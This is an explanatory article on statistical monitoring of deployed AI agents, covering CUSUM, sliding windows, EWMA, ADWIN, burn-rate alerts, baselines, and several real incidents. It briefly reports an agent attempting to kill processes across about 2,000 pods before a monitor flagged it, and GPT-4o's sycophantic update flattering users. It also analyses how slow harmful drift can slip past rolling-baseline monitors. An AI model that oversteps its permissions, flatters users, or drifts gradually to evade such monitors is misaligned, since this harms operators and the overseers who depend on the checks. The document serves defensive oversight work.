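Suppose the last 200 refunds contain ten errors. A run that covers the whole record gives an expected error rate of about 0.5%, which fits those refunds badly. A run that began 200 refunds ago starts with no information about the error rate, but still makes those results about 26,000 times as probable. If the chance of a change at any one step is 1 in 10,000, the odds for a change exactly 200 refunds ago are about 2.6 to 1, and possible changes at neighbouring points make it more probable that the rate changed around then.

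This gives the shop an error-rate estimate that adjusts how much of the record it uses. While the agent is stable, nearly all the probability is on the longest run, and the estimate uses the full record. After a clear change, the probability moves to short runs, and the old refunds lose their influence. The computation needed at each step grows with the record, but Adams and MacKay found that discarding run lengths with negligible probability can keep the average per step constant.

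### Applying the detectors to language models

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for monitoring deployed language models this way. Xie treats each interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback from users or tools. A scoring rule turns the interaction into a number, a detector such as CUSUM accumulates the numbers, and an alarm goes off at a threshold chosen using a period of normal behaviour. The method tests whether the system's behaviour has changed rather than whether a particular answer is good. An alarm could lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of one feature. The article is a proposal and reports no experiments, but Xie is clear about the difficulties.

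One problem is that interactions depend on each other, because an agent reuses earlier context and users change what they ask after seeing its answers. This can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose the refund agent has always had an error rate of 0.5%, but its errors come five at a time because one misread rule affects five similar refunds in a row. Each group raises the CUSUM score to 11.5, so the shop gets a false alarm every 1,000 refunds instead of every 6 million. The e-detector's guarantee fails too, since after the first error in a group the chance of another is far above 0.5%. Counting each group as a single event would fix most of this, if the monitor can recognise the groups.

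A version of CUSUM exists for dependent data. It replaces each likelihood ratio with one that takes all earlier observations into account, and Veeravalli and Banerjee report that it remains close to optimal when false alarms are rare. But to use it, the shop would have to know how the chance of an error depends on everything that came before, for both the healthy agent and the changed one, and it is hard to see how the shop would learn this. Xie adds that behaviour may keep shifting after the change instead of settling at a new rate.

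Another difficulty is that no single score covers everything. Xie mentions several, including calibration, human corrections and error rates for particular groups of users. In a partly simulated test in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), quality fell for one topic only. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the mild version, while one that kept a separate count for each topic did. The refund agent could likewise start to mishandle refunds in one currency while its overall error rate hardly moves. Separate counters would catch this sooner, but each one adds its own chance of a false alarm, so the thresholds have to be higher.

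The scores may also come from a language model, which can itself change. Li tested this by replacing the AI judge with a newer version. To detect such changes, the current judge rescored a fixed set of human-scored examples at regular intervals. Because the examples stay the same, a shift in the judge's scores on them means the judge has changed. A betting detector on this set correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs.

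The same experiments show that the choice of detector matters. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation, a common industry practice, raised false alarms in 75% of the streams in Li's data where nothing changed. A carefully calibrated Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, kept false alarms within its limit but detected one subtle change in the judge only 8% of the time.

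Some researchers already use CUSUM on agents. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes alarms that add up how surprising the agent's behaviour is on each of several channels. But a detector tuned on one model may not work on another. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o mini and applied unchanged to two other models detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on one and 1 of 18 on the other. This was partly because the monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40, and the first change came at turn 34. A later version without that limit still did not transfer. If the shop switches to a new underlying model, it may therefore need a new baseline and threshold, even if the old detector worked well.

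## How does the length of a recent window trade speed against false alarms?

To use CUSUM, the shop has to say in advance what a changed agent looks like. Many monitors use a simpler rule and raise an alarm when the number of errors among the most recent actions reaches a limit. The number of actions the shop chooses to count determines which changes it catches quickly.

### Four windows for the refund agent

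A fair comparison of window lengths gives every window about the same false-alarm rate. If the monitor checks its window after every refund, a false alarm occurs when the healthy agent makes an error while the window already holds one fewer error than the limit.

With a window of 200 refunds and a limit of six errors, the healthy agent averages one error per window. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each count when errors are rare and independent, and the chance of exactly five is 0.31%. The next refund is wrong 0.5% of the time, so a sixth error arrives when the window holds five about once every 65,000 refunds. These events tend to cluster, and counting each cluster once gives a false alarm about every 80,000 refunds.

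The limits in the table all give between 80,000 and 120,000 refunds per false alarm. The rates cannot match exactly because errors come in whole numbers. "Chance" is the probability that a window containing only refunds from after the change has enough errors to trigger an alarm. The delays are approximate averages.

| Window | Errors expected when healthy | Limit | Chance, new rate 5% | Delay, new rate 5% | Chance, new rate 1% | Delay, new rate 1% |
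|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 4 | 24% | 120 | 0.2% | 9,500 |
| 200 | 1 | 6 | 94% | 110 | 1.7% | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 13 | over 99% | 175 | 21% | 2,200 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 38 | over 99% | 290 | 97% | 2,500 |

The short windows catch the large change fastest but are poor at catching the small one. At an error rate of 1%, a window of 50 refunds contains half an error on average, but an alarm requires four. The agent would make about 95 wrong refunds before the alarm, compared with about 22 under the 1,000-refund window.

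The shortest window isn't the fastest even for the tenfold jump, because 50 refunds at a 5% error rate contain only 2.5 errors on average. It is most useful when the agent breaks badly. If half of all refunds suddenly went wrong, the 50-refund window would raise an alarm after about 8 refunds and the 5,000-refund window after about 26.

A long window also takes longer to show whether a repair worked, because errors from before the repair stay in it longer. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 refunds at the 5% error rate before the shop fixes it. The 5,000-refund window then holds about 70 errors and stays above its limit for roughly another 4,700 refunds, while the 200-refund window drops below its limit after about 90.

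Checking after every refund also raises the false-alarm rate, because the monitor checks many more, overlapping windows, and each could reach the error limit by chance. The earlier limit of three errors in 200 refunds gave a false alarm every 2,500 refunds with separate blocks, but gives one about every 1,250 with overlapping windows. For the limits in the table, overlapping windows produce three to six times as many false alarms as separate blocks would. But separate blocks of 5,000 refunds could delay an alarm by thousands of refunds, since the monitor counts errors only when a block is full.

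Some tasks are too short for any of these windows. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, monitors averaged quality scores over the last 10, 20 or 30 turns of a 100-turn conversation. With false alarms under control, one conversation had enough evidence to detect only very large drops in quality.

### A window without an edge

An error counts fully while it is inside an ordinary window and not at all once it leaves. The measured error rate can therefore fall on a day when the agent did nothing new, simply because an old mistake dropped out. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) avoids this by letting each mark fade gradually:

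z_t = (1 − w)z_(t−1) + w·x_t

Here x_t is 1 for a wrong refund and 0 for a correct one, z_t is the running estimate of the error rate, and w is the weight on the newest mark. Each step multiplies the weight of every older mark by 1 − w, the forgetting factor. With w = 0.01, a mark has half its original weight after 69 more refunds and 13% after 200.

An EWMA's effective length is the length of the ordinary window that would be equally noisy. The variance of a plain average of n marks is 1/n times the variance of one mark. For an EWMA with weight w that has run for a while, the factor is w/(2 − w). Setting the two factors equal gives n = 2/w − 1, so a weight of 0.01 corresponds to a window of 199 refunds.

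*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* cites a suggested default weight of 0.2, which gives an effective window length of nine. That may suit a classifier that errs often, but the refund agent averages one error in 200 actions, so a window of nine actions would nearly always contain no errors.

Control charts often set the alarm limit three standard deviations above the baseline, which can also cause false alarms when errors are rare. For w = 0.01, that limit is an estimated error rate of 2%. If the estimate starts at 0.5%, two errors within about 40 refunds will reach the limit, and a healthy agent makes two errors that close together about once every 1,100 refunds. The three-deviation rule assumes bell-shaped noise, but counts of rare errors are lopsided, so the shop should set the limit by simulation or from a healthy stretch of the log.

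How quickly should old marks fade? There is an exact answer if the true error rate wanders, moving up or down by a small random amount at every step. Let Q be the variance of each step and R the variance of the noise in a single mark. Before the next refund, the shop is uncertain about the true rate, with variance P. The best weight on the new mark is then w = P/(P + R), so the shop leans on the mark more when it knows less. The mark reduces the uncertainty to wR, and the next bit of wandering adds Q. Once this settles down, P = wR + Q, and combining the two equations gives:

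w²/(1 − w) = Q/R

For the refund agent, R is about 0.005. If its error rate typically changes by 0.1 percentage points over 1,000 refunds, Q is one billionth. The best weight is then about 0.00045, which gives an effective length of about 4,500 refunds. If the rate changes three times as much, the best effective length is a third of that, or about 1,500 refunds.

These memories are long because one pass-or-fail mark gives little information about an error rate near 0.5%. The formula also minimises the average error of the estimate, not the time to an alarm, and it suits behaviour that drifts continuously. No single weight works well for an agent that stays stable for months and then changes suddenly, because the shop needs a long memory before the change and a short one just after it.

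### Letting the data set the length

One way to handle the jump problem is to change the window's length as evidence comes in. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, an algorithm that lengthens the window while the data look stable and shortens it when they appear to have changed. Nobody has to guess a timescale beforehand, and the algorithm has mathematical bounds on both false alarms and missed changes.

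After each new mark, ADWIN considers ways of splitting its window into an older part with n₀ marks and a newer part with n₁. It compares their averages and declares a change if the difference exceeds:

ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The parameter δ sets how cautious the test is. The quantity m is always smaller than the number of marks in the shorter part, so when that part has few marks, the difference must be large to pass the test. When a split passes the test, the algorithm discards old marks and tests what remains.

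This test does badly on rare errors. With 10,000 good refunds in the window and δ at 1%, it would detect the refund agent's jump to 5% only after about 6,300 more refunds, over 300 of them wrong. It would practically never catch an agent with only 1,000 good refunds, because the older part of the window would be too small for a gap of 4.5 percentage points to count. The test performs this poorly because ε is based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any scores between 0 and 1, including scores far noisier than these. A bound that accounts for the low variance of rare errors reduces the 6,300 refunds to around 450.

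ADWIN's main strength is its estimate of the current error rate once it has detected a change. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that some marks from before an abrupt change can stay in the window. But once enough time has passed, the error of the window's average is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps since the change. Four times as many new refunds should therefore roughly halve the error, and the algorithm doesn't need to be told when the change happened.

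Adaptive windows have also helped on logs of business processes, which resemble agent logs in that each trace records the steps of one case. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) compared fixed windows with windows that started at the same length and then adjusted to the variety of the traces. With a starting length of 25 traces, adjusting the window cut the mean detection delay from 110 traces to 28. It also raised the F-score, which penalises both missed changes and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, from 0.45 to 0.85. These gains are over a poorly chosen fixed length, because a window of 25 traces was too short for the statistical test.

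### Paired long and short windows

Engineers who run large websites have the same problem with failed requests, and they often solve it by using several fixed windows at once. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's site reliability workbook, starts from a service level objective (SLO), such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The error budget is the 0.1% of requests that can fail without missing that objective. The burn rate is how fast failures use up the budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts the full 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three.

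The chapter describes problems with several simpler rules. An alert on any ten-minute window that misses the target could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its monthly goal. A 36-hour window is more selective, but after a total outage it keeps the alert on for another 36 hours. A third rule triggers an alert only after the error rate has stayed high for a set time. If that time is ten minutes, a service that failed completely for five minutes out of every ten would never set off the alert.

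Google recommends pairs of windows, with these starting values for a 99.9% target:

| Burn rate must exceed | Long window | Short window | Share of budget spent | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | Page an engineer |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | Page an engineer |
| 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | Open a ticket |
| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | Open a ticket |

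An alert fires only while both windows in a pair exceed the burn-rate limit. The long window shows that the failures have used a meaningful share of the budget, and the short window shows that they are still happening. In Google's example, 15% of requests fail for ten minutes. The short window exceeds its limit at once, and the alert starts when the long window does too, after about five minutes. When the failures stop, the short window falls below its limit within five minutes and the alert ends. The long window alone would have kept it going for an hour.

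In Claude Code, by contrast, reaching either limit on blocked actions (three in a row or twenty in a session) triggers the alarm. An either-or rule misses fewer problems than a rule that requires both, but it gives more false alarms. That tradeoff probably makes sense there because the alarm only returns control to a person who is already using the tool.

Google's numbers don't carry over directly to the refund agent. Suppose the shop sets a target of 99% correct refunds and the agent handles 1,000 a day. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the burn rate is 5, which is below both paging levels, so only a chance cluster of errors would trigger a page. The three-day pair would open a ticket after about 360 refunds, or nine hours. That may be too slow for a shop that loses money on every wrong refund.

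Windows measured in hours also become unreliable when there are few requests. Google gives the example of a service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target, where a single failure accounts for 13.9% of the failures allowed that month and would page someone immediately. Google suggests remedies including sending artificial requests and pooling several small services. A shop could likewise give its agent test refund requests with known answers. But if the agent handles the test requests well and the real ones badly, the test successes will hide the real failures.

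### A thousand agents

If a company runs 1,000 agents that each make 1,000 refunds a day, a rate of one false alarm per 100,000 refunds will produce ten false alarms a day. If only one agent a month changes, there will be about 300 false alarms for every real one, and whoever reads them will soon stop taking them seriously.

For the whole fleet to return to one false alarm in 100 days, each monitor needs an average run length of 100 million refunds instead of 100,000. This is practical with CUSUM because raising the threshold by ln(1,000), or 6.9, adds about 97 refunds to the delay after a jump to 5%, roughly doubling it. Each changed agent makes about five more wrong refunds before its alarm. With a 200-refund window, the limit has to rise from six errors to about ten, which is the average number of errors in 200 refunds at the 5% rate.

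Pooling the agents' marks works better when a change affects all of them. If an update raises every agent's error rate to 1%, a 1,000-refund window needs 2,200 refunds to detect the change, and these arrive in about three minutes across the fleet. But pooling is nearly useless for finding one bad agent, because a single agent whose error rate jumps to 5% raises the fleet's rate only from 0.5% to 0.5045%. The company therefore needs both a pooled count and a separate count for each agent.

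All these figures assume that the monitor marks each action correctly, but published false-positive rates for agent monitors vary widely. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code has one of the lowest, at 0.4%. That rate depends on a slow second stage that reasons about flagged actions; the quick first stage alone flags 8.5% of harmless ones. At a million checked actions a day, the first stage alone would produce 85,000 wrong flags, and the two stages together would produce 4,000. The second stage also raised the miss rate on real overstepping from 6.6% to 17%.

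One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions included a blocked action. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the monitor is useful, and it may be, but false positives alone could also produce that figure. At a 0.4% false-positive rate, a session with 26 harmless checked actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Without knowing how long the sessions were, it is hard to tell how many of the blocks were right.

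*SafetyDrift* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of whether an agent was about to break a safety rule, and the judge flagged 38.2% of the safe traces. Giving it a three-step window of context raised this to 47.1%, while the share of violations it caught rose only from 52.6% to 57.9%. The test was small and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the extra context may not have made the judge worse, but there is little sign that it helped.

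By contrast, the language-model judge in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* wrongly flagged only 5.2% of cases, but it caught just 55% of the failures. In the same paper, a plain program worked better where one could be written. The program recomputed each run's stated total from the tool results and gave no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor gave them in 17%. The refund shop could similarly check every payment against the order, which would verify the amount but not whether the customer was entitled to the refund.

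OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents seems to produce a manageable number of alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or about seven a day, though that count does not show how many were false alarms.

### When the baseline comes from too few actions

The limits in the window table depend on knowing that the healthy error rate is 0.5%. A new agent doesn't have the track record needed to establish this rate, and quality engineers have long known that a control chart with an estimated baseline can give far more false alarms than it was designed to give.

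Suppose the shop estimates the baseline from an agent's first 1,000 refunds. At the agent's true error rate of 0.5%, the shop should see five errors on average, but about one time in eight it will see two or fewer. If it sees two, it would estimate the healthy rate at 0.2% and set the limit for a 200-refund window at four errors instead of six. That limit would give a false alarm about every 4,000 refunds, some twenty times as often as the shop intended. Eight errors in the first 1,000 refunds would instead raise the limit to eight and slow detection.

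These mistakes do not cancel out across a fleet. If 1,000 new agents each get their own baseline from 1,000 refunds, about 125 will have two errors or fewer in those refunds. Those 125 alone would produce at least 30 false alarms a day, compared with ten from the whole fleet if every baseline were right. Agents that share a model and a task should therefore share a baseline at first, so that the company can estimate it from a million refunds.

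After 10,000 refunds, the estimated baseline usually falls between 0.43% and 0.57%, and the limit comes out at six or seven.

AWS's *Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises collecting two to four weeks of data for a baseline. Whether that is enough depends on how busy the agent is. Two weeks contain about 70 errors at 1,000 refunds a day, but only one or two at 20 a day. At the lower volume, the shop would do better to collect data until it has a set number of errors than for a set number of weeks.

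A long baseline period doesn't help if the agent then runs under different conditions. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a monitor calibrated on one model's healthy runs gave false alarms on 75% of another model's healthy runs, although the tasks and tools were the same. In a separate set of runs with no planted failures, false alarms still occurred on 36% of the healthy runs, even with the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, matched to the baseline's.

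### When one event is enough

Every window in the table needs at least four errors before it gives an alarm. That is reasonable for $20 refunds that the shop can recover, but not for emailing the customer database to a stranger, because the first email already exposes the data. Google likewise says that for rare, valuable requests that nobody retries, an alert based on error rates comes too late, and every failure may be worth investigating.

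Monitors of agents already treat some actions this way. AWS recommends sending security-related anomalies straight to a person, while performance problems start an automated investigation. Claude Code's monitor is designed never to approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand, and an organisation can add actions to the list.

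In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The monitor flagged the commands before they ran. This would have counted as one bad action among thousands in a window of any length.

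## When should the old baseline be kept, updated or discarded?

Every detector described so far compares an agent's new actions with a baseline, which can go out of date. An agent that stores notes from past cases may handle refunds differently in June than in January because it has learned from those cases. The shop may also move the agent to a newer model, rewrite its prompt or give it another tool, in which case the shop knows the date of the change. If the company that serves the model alters it without telling the shop, the shop has to discover the change before it can decide how much to rely on the old record.

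### Fixed and rolling baselines for agents that learn

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried two kinds of baseline on five simulated agents with memory, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The agents had 50 questions to answer, 40 of which had permanent answers. The other ten were like questions about the weather, and their correct answers had a 4% chance of changing at each step. Each agent started with the answers to its own share of the questions. At each step, it asked another agent five questions and could store the replies.

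When the agents kept the first answer they stored, their accuracy on questions whose answers changed fell to about 20%, no better than guessing. Agents that accepted new answers and favoured recent memories did much better. Both groups were nearly perfect on questions whose answers stayed the same. Freezing an agent's memory would therefore keep its behaviour steady and its baseline valid, but it would also make the agent worse at its job.

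To monitor the learning agents, Helm and colleagues summarised the whole group's behaviour at each step as one number, based on how similar the agents' answers were over time. They then set limits two and three standard deviations either side of a baseline average. The baseline was either fixed, using steps 100 to 300, or rolling, using the latest 200 steps.

The group drifted below the fixed baseline's lower limit and kept setting off alarms, although the agents were only keeping up with new answers. The rolling baseline's limits moved with the group, which mostly stayed inside them.

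### How a rolling baseline absorbs a change

A rolling baseline also adapts to changes that the monitor ought to report. Suppose the monitored number jumps by an amount δ and stays there, and the baseline covers the last w steps. After k steps, a fraction k/w of the baseline comes from after the jump, so its average has moved by δk/w. The gap between new behaviour and the baseline has shrunk to:

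δ(1 − k/w)

After w steps the gap is zero. Helm and colleagues prove as a lemma that from then on the chance of an alarm is exactly the false-alarm rate. By then the newest value and every value in the baseline have moved by the same δ, so δ cancels when the monitor subtracts one from the other. The monitor can therefore detect the change only during those w steps.

In practice, the signal can fade much sooner. A baseline that mixes old and new values has a larger standard deviation, which widens the limits. For example, with a baseline of 200 steps and limits at three standard deviations, the chance that a jump of four standard deviations triggers an alarm falls from about 84% on the first step to 14% after 20 steps and 0.1% after 50, if the values follow a bell curve. The monitor will almost certainly raise an alarm at the start, but someone has to act on it, because the alarms soon stop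 while the problem continues.

For the refund agent, suppose the shop counts errors in blocks of 200 and sets its limit three standard deviations above the average of the last 1,000 refunds. At an error rate of 0.5%, a block holds one error on average and the alarm needs five. Once the agent has made 1,000 refunds at 5%, a block holds ten errors on average and the alarm needs 20. (The lemma doesn't apply exactly here, because a higher error rate also makes the counts more variable.)

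CUSUM has the same weakness if it uses a rolling baseline, because it compares each new action with that baseline. Once the baseline reflects the agent's changed behavior, new actions add nothing to the running total on average, and the total retains only what it gained before then.

Suppose the shop runs a CUSUM tuned for ten times the baseline rate and re-estimates that rate from the last 1,000 refunds. After the jump to 5%, the expected CUSUM total peaks at about 6, roughly half the 11.5 needed for an alarm, so the shop would detect the jump only if errors happened to cluster. A long rolling baseline catches a sudden large jump nearly as well as a fixed one. With a baseline of 10,000 refunds, the mean delay would be about 170 refunds, compared with 160 for a fixed baseline.

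Gradual change is harder to handle. Helm and colleagues show that a rolling baseline can also absorb harmful change if it is slow enough. A fixed baseline would eventually reveal the harmful change, but it would also raise false alarms about legitimate learning. They conjecture that no monitoring procedure can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch every adversary, but their proofs cover only fixed and rolling baselines, under simplifying assumptions. One assumption is that normal values are independent and keep the same distribution. They acknowledge that this was not true even in their own simulation.

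To reduce this problem, they suggest using more than one chart, for example a rolling chart alongside a CUSUM with a rolling baseline, though they did not test this combination. The two charts miss different patterns of change, so together they should miss fewer.

What is measured probably matters as much as which chart is used. Helm and colleagues tracked how the agents' answers changed, which is expected when agents learn. But learning should not lower the share of *correct* answers to the 40 permanent questions. Similarly, the refund shop could let its baseline for the mix of refund types follow the seasons but keep a fixed limit on the share of wrong payments. This only works for behaviour that somebody can mark as right or wrong.

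When a learning agent gets worse, the shop may be able to remove the cause instead of resetting the whole agent. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for the memory responsible. They return the agent to the point just before an action, remove the suspicious content from one memory, and rerun the rest of the task to see what changes. This is too slow for live use, so they train a smaller model on the results to estimate each memory's risk before the agent acts.

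### An update that passed its tests

When an update is known, the developer knows when to check for changes in behaviour, but it can still look at the wrong evidence, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model in ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

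The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the numbers were good. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

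The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the older version, which took about 24 hours. Detection took about three days from the first release. That is fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users to provide evidence.

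More data of the same kind would not have helped much, because users were rating flattering answers highly. A monitor that tracked only thumbs-up ratings might have recorded the update as an improvement, whatever its baseline. Judging the agent in the refund example by customer satisfaction would create the same problem, since satisfaction would probably rise if the agent started overpaying everyone.

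A model's name may not show whether an old baseline still applies. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, all under the same name, so a track record filed under "GPT-4o" would have mixed the behaviour of several models.

### Faults that affected only some of the traffic

Detection was slower at Anthropic in August and September 2025, when three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the first to August 5, when some requests to the Sonnet 4 model began going to servers set up for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which peaked at 16% on August 31.

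The other two faults began while the first was still active. InfoQ (2025) reports that a wrong setting on some servers corrupted output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and from Sonnet 4 for just over a week. A compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The symptoms differed between hardware platforms, so users' complaints did not point to any one cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted it took too long to notice the problems internally.

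Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, 30 days after the fault began. On September 12, it announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes of the reported problems and put mitigations in place. It finished rolling out the routing fix on September 18.

An overall average can hide such faults, as well as one bad topic or one bad agent in a fleet. If the refund agent's error rate were 5% on misrouted requests and 0.5% on the rest, its overall error rate would be 0.54% when 0.8% of requests were misrouted and 1.2% when misrouting peaked at 16%.

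But the faulty requests were clustered. Once one of a user's requests went to a wrong server, later ones tended to as well, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some customers could therefore have had a bad agent for a whole session while the average looked normal. A monitor would have to count errors by session or server to detect this.

A later incident affected an agent even though the underlying model had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in spring 2026:

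| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce waiting | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

The first change was deliberate, and Anthropic told users about it. The second was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and staff use of the product. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic tested the third change for weeks without finding a problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation.

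Anthropic started investigating complaints in early March, but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback. The changes again overlapped and affected different users, so there was no single change point to find.

These cases fall between known and unannounced updates. Anthropic knew it had released a change on March 26 but didn't know what the change did. A log of release dates would still have helped, because a monitor can run a more sensitive test around each date than would be practical every day.

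### Detecting a change that nobody announced

A company that uses a provider's model may not even have the release dates. Providers often offer dated version names, which suggest that the model behind each name stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, checked this for OpenAI using the fingerprint code that the company returns with its answers to identify the system configuration. In 69,600 observations over two months, none of the six model names they tested, including the dated ones, kept a stable fingerprint.

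A new fingerprint could reflect a change in the serving software that has no effect on refunds, so it does not show that the agent behaves differently. Ristea and Mavroudis make the narrower point that a test result applies to the system that was tested, and that later users need a way to tell whether they have the same system. Likewise, the shop's track record of 10,000 refunds is evidence about the configurations that handled them, and the name alone does not show whether today's configuration is one of those.

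*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to check for changes in the model itself. The method sends the model the single letter "x" and requests one token, a word or piece of a word, in reply. Some providers also return log probabilities, which show how likely each of the top candidates for that token was. Most changes to a model alter nearly all its weights, so they can shift these probabilities even when the prompt is meaningless.

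Token log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages. It averages each token's log probability over a set of replies from each of two periods and measures how far apart the averages are. It then shuffles the replies between the two sets many times, measuring the difference again each time. If the original difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the model has probably changed.

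Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The method could detect a single step of further training. It told changed models from unchanged ones somewhat better than a test with 100 algebra questions, and much better than an existing method that compares longer samples of text. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the text samples.

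Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 model endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Almost all involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to be stable. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. The researchers also asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

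Without confirmation, some of the 37 may be false alarms, but the alarm rule was strict. A difference had to exceed a fixed minimum and also be more than 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The monitor compared each 24 hourly samples with the previous 24, so any lasting change would have become part of the rolling baseline within two days. That is acceptable here because the aim is to record the date of the change. The shop can then decide separately what to do with its old record.

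This method needs log probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. The alternative in *You've Changed* (2025) needs only ordinary text. It collects answers to the same prompts at different times and compares them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. It can also detect some changes in the instructions given to a model.

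If a model's weights are public, a customer can compare the provider's service with a genuine copy. For each prompt, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks one answer from the provider among several from the copy. It then checks whether the ranks are evenly spread, as they should be if the two models are the same. The paper argues that providers have an incentive to substitute smaller or compressed models, which cost less to run. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

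Neither kind of check would replace the monitor of the agent's work. A one-token probe could miss a fault that affects few requests. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, an hourly probe sent to a random server would reach a wrong one about once every five days. A probe sent straight to the model would have missed all three Claude Code changes, because they were in the software around the model.

### Edits to an agent's skill files

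Some of that surrounding software is plain text, which makes changes easier to see. Many agents read skill files, written instructions for particular tasks, which people or the agents themselves may edit. An edit to the refund agent's instructions gives the shop an exact change point before the agent issues any refunds under the new text.

*Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) scores such edits for one trait, the tendency to seek sensitive data. It uses a text-embedding model, which turns each file into a list of numbers so that files with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting the list for the original file from the list for the edited file gives the direction of the edit. A simple regression fitted to labelled examples identifies the direction that corresponds to more data-seeking, and a new edit's score measures how far it points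 that way.

The method correctly identified whether the trait had increased or decreased in 91.2% of 68 edits, each time without having trained on that edit. Keyword rules were right for 63.2%, and GPT-5.4 was right for all 68 when simply asked. The small method is still attractive for frequent checks because it is quick and always gives the same score for the same edit, but the larger model looks like the better choice for high-stakes decisions.

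Leshin and colleagues wrote the edits themselves and made them clearly raise or lower the trait, so real edits may be harder to judge. On a working agent, the highest-scoring edit added remote access and the ability to set up virtual machines. The edit was sensible to flag but wasn't evidence that the agent had done anything wrong.

Another suggestion is to add up the scores of successive edits to the same skill. This keeps the original file as a fixed reference, so a long series of small edits in one direction remains visible. Errors in the scores also add up, so the total needs an occasional check against the original file.

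### Carrying over part of an old record

Once the shop knows that the agent has changed, it has to decide how much the old record still counts. It could keep everything, start again from zero, or keep the old record at a reduced weight. Let the old record have n₀ actions and e₀ errors, the new one n₁ actions and e₁ errors, and let λ be the weight on each old action. The estimated error rate is:

(λe₀ + e₁)/(λn₀ + n₁)

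Suppose the refund agent has made 20 errors in 400 refunds since an update. With full carry-over, its estimated error rate is 70/10,400, or 0.67%. With a reset, it is 20/400, or 5%. At a weight of 2%, the 10,000 old refunds count as 200 refunds with one error, and the estimate is 21/600, or 3.5%.

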